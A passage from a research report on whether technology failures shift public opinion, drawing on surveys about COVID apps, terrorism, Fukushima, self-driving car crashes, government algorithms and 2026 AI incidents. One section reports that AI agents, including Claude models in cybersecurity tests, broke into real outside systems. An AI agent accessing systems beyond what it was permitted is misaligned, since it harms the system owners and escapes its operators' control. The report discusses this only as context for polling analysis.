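American answers changed very little. The average rating in the third round was significantly lower than in the first two, but only by about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. In Germany, willingness to use every kind of app fell in November 2020 and then recovered at least partly. A German survey that stopped after two rounds would have shown a decline, and one that skipped the second round would have shown little change for most kinds of app.

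The researchers suspect that Germans saw little use for the apps in November because they were entering a lockdown and meeting fewer people. This does not easily explain the pattern in Britain, where support for the NHS app also dropped during a November lockdown but rose during the stricter one that winter.

Health certificates were the exception to the general decline. Germans were more willing to use them in May 2021 than at the start. The questionnaire had not changed, but people probably understood it differently. In June 2020, a "health certificate" app was an unfamiliar idea inspired by Chinese systems. By the following May, Germans were debating whether proof of vaccination should give people access to more of public life, so the app now offered its users a benefit.

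Some preferences did not shift with the pandemic. In all three rounds and both countries, people were less willing to use an app if it could identify them or if it sent data to private companies or law enforcement. As in the British panel, actual use did not follow willingness. The share of Germans who said they used a COVID-19 app rose from 4% in June to 39% in November, while willingness to use the invented apps fell. The obvious reason is that the official app came out between the two surveys.

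### Twenty years of opinion after 11 September

Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) tracks the share of Americans who said the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to fight terrorism. It was 55% a few weeks after the attacks, 40% in January 2007 and 27% in 2009.

Support then rose again. *Ten Years After 9/11* (Heimlich, 2011) reports that 40% thought it necessary in August 2011, up 13 points from the previous reading. If each poll had interviewed only 1,000 people, the margin of error for the change would have been about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The attempted bombings of an airliner at the end of 2009 and in Times Square in 2010 may have contributed, as may the approaching tenth anniversary. The polls cannot separate these causes, but they show that a fall in support need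 not be permanent, so the pattern is not simply one of fear wearing off.

AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans in 2011 were willing to sacrifice rights and freedoms to protect the country from terrorism. The share fell to just over half by 2015 and was about the same in 2021. Pew found only 40% in favour of giving up liberties in 2011, but it asked a different question, and people can be willing to make a sacrifice without thinking that everyone must. Each series shows a clear fall, which would be missed by comparing Pew's 2001 figure with AP-NORC's 2021 figure, because the two are almost the same.

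### What other terrorist attacks add

The attacks of 2001 were exceptional, so they are a risky model for other crises. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined 326 studies covering more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. The average correlation with terrorism was 0.131 for political conservatism, a category that includes putting security above civil liberties, 0.126 for hostility to outgroups, and 0.090 for rallying around the nation and its leaders.

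These averages are small but not trivial. Suppose half the people in a study were exposed to an attack, and half of the whole sample favoured a tough security law. A correlation of 0.131 would then mean that about 57% of the exposed group supported the law, compared with about 43% of the others. The true effect of an attack may be smaller. Surveys that measured everything at one time produced stronger results, and people with tougher views in those surveys may simply have been more inclined to worry about terrorism.

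Effects were also larger in studies of Islamist violence and in studies from the United States or Israel. The evidence that people rally around leaders seems to come largely from the surge of support for President Bush after 2001. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024) conclude in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* that much of the European evidence similarly rested on unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo.

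A meta-analysis of this kind measures how large the effects are, not how long they last. Most studies that compare people interviewed just before and just after an attack cover no more than a month. Monthly surveys of British voters, which cover a longer period, show that the belief that the risk of terrorism was getting worse remained well above its earlier level for at least four months after the London bombings of July 2005. After the smaller attacks at Glasgow airport in 2007 and on the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, it returned to about its earlier level within four months. But these questions concerned fear and perceived risk, which may fade at a different speed from support for a policy.

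Public attitudes can still shift when attacks are repeated. In *Islamist Terrorism Continues to Affect Political Attitudes*, Germann, Godefroidt and Mendez (2022) tested whether people react less each time, using an online tool with which thousands of British voters compared their views with those of the parties every day. The London Bridge attacks of 2017 and 2019 both happened while the tool was running, and both increased support for restrictive security policies. People who use such a tool are more interested in politics than most, and both attacks fell during election campaigns, when politicians quickly responded with policies of their own.

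### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In the cases so far, a government offered technology as a remedy. Nuclear power is a better comparison for a serious AI failure because the technology itself was the source of the danger. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and public opinion afterwards took a different course in each country.

In the United States, Gallup found 57% in favour of nuclear energy days before the Fukushima accident and 57% again a year later. An annual poll can miss a dip that lasts a few months, but these results rule out a large and lasting loss of support over that year. Support was down to 44% in 2016 and rose to 61% in 2025. The low came five years after the accident and probably had more to do with energy prices than with Fukushima.

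Japanese opposition to restarting idle nuclear reactors lasted for over a decade after the Fukushima accident. In February 2023, for the first time since the accident, an Asahi Shimbun poll found more people in favour of restarting them (51%) than against (42%). By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of imported fuel. Memories of the accident may have faded, but the timing suggests that many people changed their minds because electricity had become expensive.

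In Germany, the shift in opinion after the 2011 Fukushima accident later faded or reversed, but the policy adopted in response stayed in place. The government ordered the country's oldest reactors offline within days of the accident, and parliament voted that summer to close the rest. When the last three shut in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong.

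### Why some shifts fade and others persist

The best-supported explanation is that acceptance lasts as long as people can see what a measure is for. German opinion on medical records, contact data and health certificates fits this explanation, and so does Japanese opinion on reactors. But the evidence consists of comparisons between survey questions, and researchers proposed most of the explanations after seeing the results. Goetzen and colleagues found that some changes in American privacy attitudes lasted into 2021. Their finding is compatible with the explanation but does not really test it, because they did not ask people what they thought the data uses were good for.

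Party loyalty probably matters too, at least in the United States. Between 2007 and 2009, when Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush, the share of Republicans who thought it necessary to give up civil liberties fell from 51% to 34%. That 17-point fall was larger than the 13-point fall among the public as a whole, as we would expect if people are more willing to hand powers to a president from their own party. But if Republicans made up 30% of the sample, they would account for only about 5 of those 13 points, so most of the decline must have come from other people, for other reasons.

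Policy changes clearly affect what people do, but their effect on what people think is less certain. Venues reopened between the fifth and sixth NHS surveys, and 62% of those who reinstalled the app by July 2021 did so because they needed to scan a code. Support fell over the same months. A rule can therefore keep a system in use without keeping it popular, and the German reactor closures show that a law can also stay in force after most people have turned against it.

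The evidence on personal loss is weak and partly contradictory. Horowitz and colleagues found that support for autonomous surgery held up among Americans who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, but they measured this only once. In *52 Weeks Later*, people who had tested positive were generally more willing to use COVID-19 apps, but by the third round the Americans among them were less likely to use one, after adjusting for other differences. In the British panel, people who thought they had recently had the virus were more likely both to install the app and to delete it. Infection may convince some people that the danger is real and others that it has passed. No study here followed bereaved people for long enough to show whether their views last longer than anyone else's.

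Repeated events can renew a shift, but not reliably. The second London Bridge attack moved opinion as the first had, but a new wave of infections in late 2021 did not revive support for the NHS app. One difference is that voters after an attack were judging policies in general, while app users were judging a particular product that they had had a year to become disappointed with. If that is the reason, a new emergency may revive support for the idea of a technology more easily than support for a system people already know, though nobody has tested this directly.

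## Surveys after self-driving car crashes and failed government algorithms

Self-driving cars are a closer guide than nuclear power to how the public reacts to AI failures, because AI does the driving and a crash can be tied to a date, a place and a manufacturer. American pollsters were also asking about the cars before one first killed a pedestrian, which provides a baseline for later surveys.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

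In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The motoring organisation AAA had surveyed Americans by telephone the previous December and surveyed them again in April. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that the share of US drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% to 73%. The figure had barely changed by the following January, when AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) put it at 71%.

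If each survey reached about 1,000 people, the 10-point rise has a margin of error of about 4 points, or 5 with a design effect of 1.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The later 2-point fall is well within the margin.

The rise looks less dramatic as part of a longer series. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that fear had dropped from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. That 15-point drop was larger than the rise after the crash, and no single event obviously explains it. If the December sample was unusually relaxed about the cars, part of the April rise was a return to normal.

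Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) points to a second high-profile death in March, the same month as the Tempe crash, in a Tesla running on Autopilot. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise, but people who had heard about both crashes may not have distinguished it from a self-driving system. We can't tell from AAA's question how much each crash contributed to the rise.

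AAA found the largest increase among Millennials, from 49% to 64%. With about 250 Millennials in each survey, the margin of error for this change would be nearly 9 points. Chance also tends to exaggerate the change in whichever group shows the largest one, so this is weak evidence that younger drivers reacted more strongly than others.

### Pittsburgh residents who shared the road with the cars

Most of AAA's respondents had probably never encountered a self-driving car, but many people in Pittsburgh had, because Uber began testing them there in September 2016. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, surveyed residents in early 2017 (1,119 responses) and again after the Tempe crash (795 responses).

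The second survey asked how Herzberg's death had affected people's opinion of sharing the road with the cars. According to BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019), about 60% reported no change, 37% said their opinion had become more negative, and nearly 3% more positive. These figures depend on people's memory of their earlier views.

Answers to the questions BikePGH repeated from 2017 changed much less. About 70% approved of Pittsburgh as a testing ground and 19% disapproved, which BikePGH describes as no significant change. Respondents also felt slightly safer around the cars than before. People may have disliked what happened in Tempe without wanting the tests to stop. Growing familiarity may also have offset the effect of the crash, since 53% had now cycled near a self-driving car, up from 35%.

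A change in who answered the surveys could have hidden a small loss of support. BikePGH's members supplied 29% of the responses in 2017 and nearly half in 2019. BikePGH's *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) reports that about 10% of members disapproved of the tests, compared with between 16% and 20% of the public. At those rates, the larger share of members alone would have lowered overall disapproval by about 2 points. Both samples were self-selected, so a margin of error would mean little.

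In the written comments, many respondents remained hopeful about the technology but had lost trust in Uber, and some accused the company of trying to shift responsibility onto Herzberg and the safety driver. AAA asked only about self-driving vehicles in general, so its results could not separate trust in the technology from trust in Uber. An experiment can more easily test whether distrust of one company spreads to its competitors.

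### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi from General Motors' Cruise unit then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit later that month. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* reports that the state accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, so the public could react to an alleged cover-up as well as a technical failure.

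AAA's surveys show no rise in fear after the accident. The table gives the main results of the whole series. A dash marks a figure missing from the published accounts used here.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Would trust | Unsure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 78% | — | — | Telephone |
| December 2017 | 63% | — | — | Telephone |
| April 2018 | 73% | 20% | 7% | Telephone |
| January 2019 | 71% | — | — | Telephone |
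| 2022 | 55% | — | — | Mostly online |
| January 2023 | 68% | 9% | 23% | Mostly online |
| January 2024 | 66% | 9% | 25% | Mostly online |
| Early 2025 | 61% | 13% | 26% | Mostly online |

The figures from before and after the change of method are not comparable. The share of unsure respondents was 7% in April 2018 and at least 23% in each later survey that reports it, an increase that may have as much to do with the method as with opinion. The 63% in 2017 and the 61% in 2025 therefore do not show that fear has returned to its level before the Tempe crash.

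The last survey before the Cruise accident had 949 respondents, and AAA Oregon/Idaho's *AAA Survey finds Drivers remain Anxious about Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives 1,010 for the first one after it. Combining their published margins of error gives a margin of 5.9 points for the change in fear, which could be anywhere from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. The accident could therefore have had a small effect, or fear could have jumped in October and subsided by January.

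The largest rise in fear in the newer series, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, came before the accident. AAA Oregon/Idaho (2023) attributes it to well-publicised crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver-assistance systems. That explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. If it is right, a run of crashes involving ordinary cars with partial automation raised fear more than the accident that ended Cruise's service in San Francisco.

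InsideEVs reports that in the latest figures, from a sample of 888 people, fear fell 5 points from the year before and trust rose 4. The fall in fear is within its margin of error, and the rise in trust is only about equal to its margin of error.

A second national series was also flat. The research company JD Power scores people's comfort with self-driving vehicles and their interest in buying one on a single index from 0 to 100. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) gives scores of 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in 2026. The company published the 2023 score two days after the accident, too soon for the interviews to reflect it.

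Over a longer period, confidence in full automation has declined. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a probability sample of about 2,000 drivers a year. Comfort with driverless taxis and trust in cars that need no human attention both fell significantly, while trust in systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision rose. The researchers suggest that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have raised doubts, but they tested for a seven-year trend, not for a change after any one event.

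Some households answered more than once, so 316 drivers can be followed from 2019 or 2020 to 2024 or 2025. In their first survey, 107 of them said they would be most comfortable owning a car that could drive itself without their attention, at least under some conditions. Half of these (54 people) later chose less automation, while 27 others moved the opposite way. The preference for such cars fell from 34% to 25%, and the margin of error for the change was about 5.5 points. These drivers don't represent the whole population, and they lived through a pandemic as well as the Cruise accident, but the decline is not just due to surveying different people.

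Answers to national surveys also come from people who know little about self-driving cars. In January 2024, one in ten drivers told AAA that they could already buy a car that drives itself while they sleep, and three in ten were unsure. JD Power found that only 43% of consumers could correctly identify full automation that year, and 58% could in 2026. Many people surveyed after the Cruise accident may not have known what Cruise was, or how its cars differed from Teslas.

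San Franciscans knew the cars much better, and their support rose despite the accident. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that in September 2023, just before the accident, 44% of the city's voters supported allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers there and 51% opposed it. In July 2025, 67% of 802 voters were in favour and 29% against. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours the technology, but its question was neutral, and a 23-point rise is far too large to be sampling error.

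The accident may still have harmed public opinion. Support could have dropped that autumn and recovered by 2025. The baseline may also have been low, because Cruise cars had already been in other serious incidents, including a collision with a fire engine.

The cars on the road had also changed by 2025. Cruise was gone, and voters were mostly judging Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) credits Waymo's safety record with winning over sceptics. The most common reason supporters gave, cited by 30%, was that the cars were safer than human drivers. This fits GrowSF's explanation, though two separate samples can't confirm that sceptics changed their minds. If the explanation is right, removing the company that failed may have helped the rest of the industry.

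A more recent San Francisco Chronicle survey of 1,077 registered voters, reported by Mass Transit in 2026, found that 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% had a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings. This does not show that support fell from 67% to 42%, because GrowSF's question had no option for mixed feelings, and someone with mixed feelings can still think the city should allow the cars.

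### Riding in the cars and living near them

The contrast between San Francisco and the country as a whole suggests that experience with self-driving cars makes people more tolerant of failures. Two surveys comparing people who have ridden in the cars with people who haven't seem to support this. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. Among the 7% who had ridden in one, nearly 72% would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a similar gap from a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had never tried it.

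Self-selection could explain the whole gap, because people who are terrified of driverless cars don't order one. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, comfortable riders make up about 5% of all adults, while about 25% of adults are comfortable riding alone. People who already liked the idea could therefore account for all the comfortable riders, even if no ride changed anyone's mind. Riders also differ from other people in education. Adults with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education or an associate degree, and more educated people tend to be more comfortable anyway.

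People have less choice about meeting self-driving cars on the street than about ordering a ride in one, and in Pittsburgh, meeting them made much less difference to attitudes. In 2017, 16% of the public who had cycled near a self-driving car disapproved of the tests, compared with 20% of those who had not. Among BikePGH's members there was no difference. BikePGH concluded that experience makes people more likely to accept the cars, but a gap of 4 points between groups of about 400 could easily be due to chance.

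Living in a city with robotaxis does not guarantee approval either. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. Most remained sceptical of the cars' safety, and only 5% had recently used one. Part of the contrast with San Francisco may come from differences in the questions, since a person can doubt that a car is safe to ride in and still accept it on the road.

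None of these comparisons tests whether experience dampens the reaction to a crash, because they measure how favourable people are, not how much their views change. Pittsburgh comes closest, because opinion there held steady between early 2017 and the second survey. However, national fear was lower in January 2019 (71%) than in January 2017 (78%), so opinion did not worsen in the rest of the country over that period either. A proper test would compare how opinion changes from just before a crash to just after it in cities with and without the cars, a difference-in-differences design. To isolate the effect of riding, researchers could offer free rides by lottery and compare all the winners, including those who declined, with the losers.

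Riding in a self-driving car does not seem to reduce people's wish for control, even if it makes them more comfortable. Batur and Pendyala found that three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and that people who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to want this as people who had not.

### Failed government algorithms

Unlike someone who distrusts robotaxis and can usually take another taxi, a student cannot choose a different exam regulator. When a government algorithm fails, people may lose trust in the algorithm, the agency that ran it, or government generally. Biały and colleagues note that trust in institutions can be a proxy for confidence in AI systems. A person who tells a pollster that she distrusts a benefits algorithm may really distrust the benefits office.

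England's exam grading in 2020 shows how hard it is to separate the three. After the government cancelled exams because of COVID-19, the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teachers' proposed grades. Nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' assessments, and the government dropped the model within days. Prime Minister Boris Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm", although officials had chosen the model and ministers had defended it. The pandemic was also affecting trust in government, so a fall in trust that August could have had several causes.

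Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and used the result to claim that they had been overpaid welfare. This was not AI in the usual sense. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits while out of work in the second. The calculation would show an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The scheme ran for several years before the government conceded that it was unlawful, so it is hard to choose a baseline for measuring changes in attitudes. A survey in 2018 would have come after the failure for people who had received a debt notice, but before it for people who had never heard of the scheme.

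In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and one of its tools was a model that scored applications for risk. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, yet the prime minister's party won the most seats in the general election two months later. Votes don't measure trust, but the result is a reason not to assume that a scandal of this size turned the public against its government.

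To find out which attitudes each scandal changed, researchers would need surveys from before and after it that asked separately about the algorithm, the agency and the government. A question about an uninvolved agency would also help. If trust in the Dutch tax authority fell while trust in the office that issues driving licences did not, the damage was probably specific to the tax authority. If both fell equally, the cause may have been a wider loss of trust in government. Hostile press coverage can't replace these surveys, because it records what journalists and their sources thought.

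A national sample may also miss the people who were harmed. If an algorithm wrongly accused 1% of adults, a poll of 1,000 would include about ten of them. Even if all ten lost trust completely, the national figure would fall by at most 1 point.

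## Opinion polls and the AI incidents of 2026

By 2026, American pollsters were asking about AI in general almost every month. Such frequent polling lets researchers compare opinion after an incident with the trend before it, which few of the surveys on car crashes allowed. Two sets of events made this comparison worth trying. Between July and September, several companies disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had entered other companies' systems. In November, a week of technology failures hit banks, software companies and air travel. The failures drew attention to AI, although nobody had shown that AI caused them.

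### Separating an event from a trend

In a hypothetical series of polls, 50% of people call AI dangerous in January, 53% in April and 56% in July. An AI system fails badly in August, and the October figure is 59%. That 3-point rise matches the earlier trend, so it is no evidence that the failure had any effect. If the October figure were 66%, it would be 7 points above the trend, and the failure would be one possible reason.

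Something else may have shifted opinion between July and October, such as an election campaign in which candidates attacked AI companies. The difference-in-differences method from the German study of health data can help account for this, with projected figures in place of the earlier ones. The comparison question should cover a topic that a general turn against AI would affect but that the failure gave people no new reason to worry about. For a hacking incident, that could be AI's effect on jobs. If the jobs answer were 2 points above its own trend, the estimated effect of the failure would be 7 minus 2, or 5 points.

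Projecting a trend reduces precision, because the projection includes the sampling error of every poll behind it. For equally spaced polls that each have a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for a simple change between two of them is 4.2 points. The margin for the gap between a new poll and a straight line projected from earlier ones is 7.3 points with two earlier polls, 5.5 with three and 4.7 with four. The 7-point gap in the example therefore exceeds the margin with three earlier polls but not with two. Subtracting a comparison question adds further error.

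All of this assumes that pollsters used identical wording each time, which, as the polls of 2026 show, they often did not.

### American opinion before the incidents

Pew Research Center has the longest series. Since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), shows the share who were more concerned than excited.

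| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Pew published its 2026 figures on 18 August, after Anthropic's first disclosure about its agents. But the interviews took place on 22–28 June, according to the question list (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the answers cannot be a reaction to the disclosure. Sorting polls by publication date would wrongly count this one as taken afterward.

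The national figure has barely moved since 2023, but only because opposite changes among age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The margin of error for that fall would be about 5 points even if each survey had reached only 700 people in the older group. Measuring the effect of an incident in late 2026 would therefore require a separate baseline for each age group. Concern among the youngest adults had risen by 8 points in each of the previous two years, so another 8-point rise by summer 2027 would only continue that trend.

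On other questions, opinion was already worsening before the summer. McClain and Park also report that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A Quinnipiac University poll in March found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). If Quinnipiac had waited until the autumn to repeat the question, the whole rise might have looked like a response to the agent incidents.

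In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026), close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Comparing 2026 with 2025 alone can therefore mislead, because it makes a return to the earlier level look like a sharp new loss of confidence.

### A shift after a product launch

The largest break in Pew's series came after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Concern rose by only 1 point between the 2021 and 2022 surveys. At that pace it would have reached about 39% in 2023, but it reached 52%. The 2022 survey took place in December, when ChatGPT had already been available for a few weeks. Opinion moved only over the following months, so the launch alone does not explain the rise.

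*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift in Switzerland on a more specific question, the use of AI in decisions that affect people's lives. It compares surveys of about 1,500 people before ChatGPT's launch and about 1,500 after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. For two independent samples of that size, each change has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gaps in acceptance by education, language and gender also widened.

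The Swiss study measured acceptance only once before the launch, so it cannot show whether acceptance was already falling. Pew's figures were flat in 2021 and 2022, which makes an earlier decline less likely, but they come from another country and measure a general feeling about AI, not acceptance of its use in decisions. Together the two sources are fairly good evidence that attitudes to AI can worsen substantially without a disaster. They also suggest that people do not always become more comfortable with a technology as they become more familiar with it.

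### Why polls taken days apart disagreed

Much of the polling in 2026 was about whether AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said it was. The table combines these with earlier results from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and from YouGov's weekly survey with The Economist (YouGov, 2026). The last column is 100% minus the other answers, so it includes rounding error.

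| Interviews in 2026 | Poll | Answer counted | Share | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23–26 January | Fox News | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 2% |
| 17–23 February | Pew | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 16% |
| 9–11 May | Economist/YouGov | AI development is moving too fast | 71% | 0% |
| 29 May–1 June | Economist/YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% | 12% |
| 25–27 July | Economist/YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% | 11% |
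| 16–18 September | CBS News/YouGov | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 1% |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | 4% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 1% |
| 2–5 October | Economist/YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 7% |

The CBS News and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and differ by 22 points. Unlike the CBS question, Quinnipiac's included a reason to slow down, the need to evaluate safety, and a stopping point. Comparing Fox News's January figure with Quinnipiac's September figure would appear to show an 18-point turn against AI after the summer's incidents, while using the CBS figure instead would appear to show a slight recovery.

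Smaller differences in the answer options matter too. The Economist/YouGov figure fell from 71% in early May to 65% at the end of the month, but YouGov notes that the polls asked a "similar question", not the same one. The first result included only people with an opinion, while 12% of those in the second had none. Excluding them raises the second figure to 74%, which turns the 6-point fall into a 3-point rise.

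The same problem affects the AP-NORC figure of 64% in late September, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). It is almost identical to Pew's 63% in February, and both surveys used probability panels, but Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among people who gave an opinion, the figure appears to drop 10 points, from 75% in February to 65% in September. Neither comparison is a reliable measure of whether attitudes changed over those seven months, because nobody knows how the unsure people would have answered if pressed.

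### AI agents in other companies' systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Agents operated by OpenAI and Meta also intruded on outside systems. These failures were clearly salient because AI systems did the damage and the companies that built them said so.

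The best available test of the incidents' effect is the Economist/YouGov question on whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov interviewed 1,559 adult citizens on 25–27 July, just before Anthropic's first disclosure, and 63% said yes, compared with 71% in early October. The 8-point rise is larger than the margin of error for the change, about 4.7 points, and the two readings before August, 65% and 63%, show no upward trend that would explain it.

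However, the October figure comes from registered voters and the July figure from all adult citizens. If a quarter of citizens are not registered, and in July they were 15 points less likely than registered voters to think AI was advancing too quickly, then almost 67% of registered voters thought so in July, and the rise to 71% would be within the margin of error. Registered voters also tend to have firmer opinions, which may be why the share with no opinion fell from 11% to 7%. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was advancing too quickly rose from 71% to 76%, an increase about equal to its margin of error. Concern about AI's speed probably grew between July and October, but the increase may have been much less than 8 points.

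AI's importance as a political issue shows a clearer break from the earlier trend. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share that included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. It rose by about half a point a month from December to August, and at that pace would have reached 12% by October. The actual October figure was 9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points if each poll reached about 1,000 people.

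The other issues on the list also provide a rough comparison. A general rise in anxiety about the country would not favour one issue over another, yet the share of people choosing AI as a priority grew more than the share for any other issue Navigator tested that year. The comparison is imperfect because people could choose only five issues, so any gain for AI had to come from another issue. Choosing AI as a priority does not show what someone wants done about it, though two-thirds wanted more regulation.

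Support for regulation is less informative. It rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, a change probably too large to be chance, but those are only two poll results, ten months apart. By March, Quinnipiac had already found that opinion on AI's personal effects was worsening, so support for regulation could have risen before any of the disclosures.

Even where opinion clearly departed from its trend, events other than the break-ins could also explain the change. As Hendrix recounts, industry leaders including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for slower AI development, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown. Democrats then attacked the administration's resistance to regulation during the midterm campaign. Also in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its British survey to a week of public warnings about AI. American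 party politics is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Britain had no midterm elections, but the warnings and the news of the break-ins reached both countries.

Party differences suggest that politics had a considerable effect on opinion in the United States. In the Economist/YouGov series, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly at the start of June. The figures were 68% and 56% in July, and 82% and 59% in October, so the gap grew from 5 points to 12 and then 23. Between July and October, the increase was 11 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a margin of error of 8.5 points, based on about 450 people from each party in each poll. Republicans and Democrats could read about the same break-ins, but their party leaders told them different things.

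This divergence has a longer history. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews on 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. To estimate the effect of the incidents, an analyst would have to project a separate trend for each party, as for each age group.

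What counts as an effect of the incidents is also debatable. If company leaders called for a slowdown partly because their agents had broken into other systems, any change in opinion caused by their warnings was an indirect effect of the break-ins. Researchers should include that change if they want to know whether failures move opinion by any route, but not if they want to know how people react to the failure itself. For the latter, they would need polls from the weeks between the first disclosure and the September warnings. Navigator's August reading comes closest. It was 4 points above December's, but a rise of that size over eight months could just as well be the older trend.

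Two other findings are easy to misread as effects of the incidents. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll by ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for eliminating many jobs and 33% for causing human extinction. Hacking may have come first because AI agents had just hacked some systems, but people may have feared it just as much in the spring. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared two weeks after Anthropic's last disclosure in the series, but the new high could have occurred without the incidents, since a steadily rising trend sets one at nearly every reading.

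None of these polls can show that an AI incident in 2026 caused public opinion to depart from its existing trend. AI rose as a political priority much faster after August than before, and concern about the speed of AI probably grew as well. The break-ins could plausibly have caused both changes, but so could the warnings, the president's response and the election campaign, and no published comparison separates their effects.

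### The November outages

From 11 to 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

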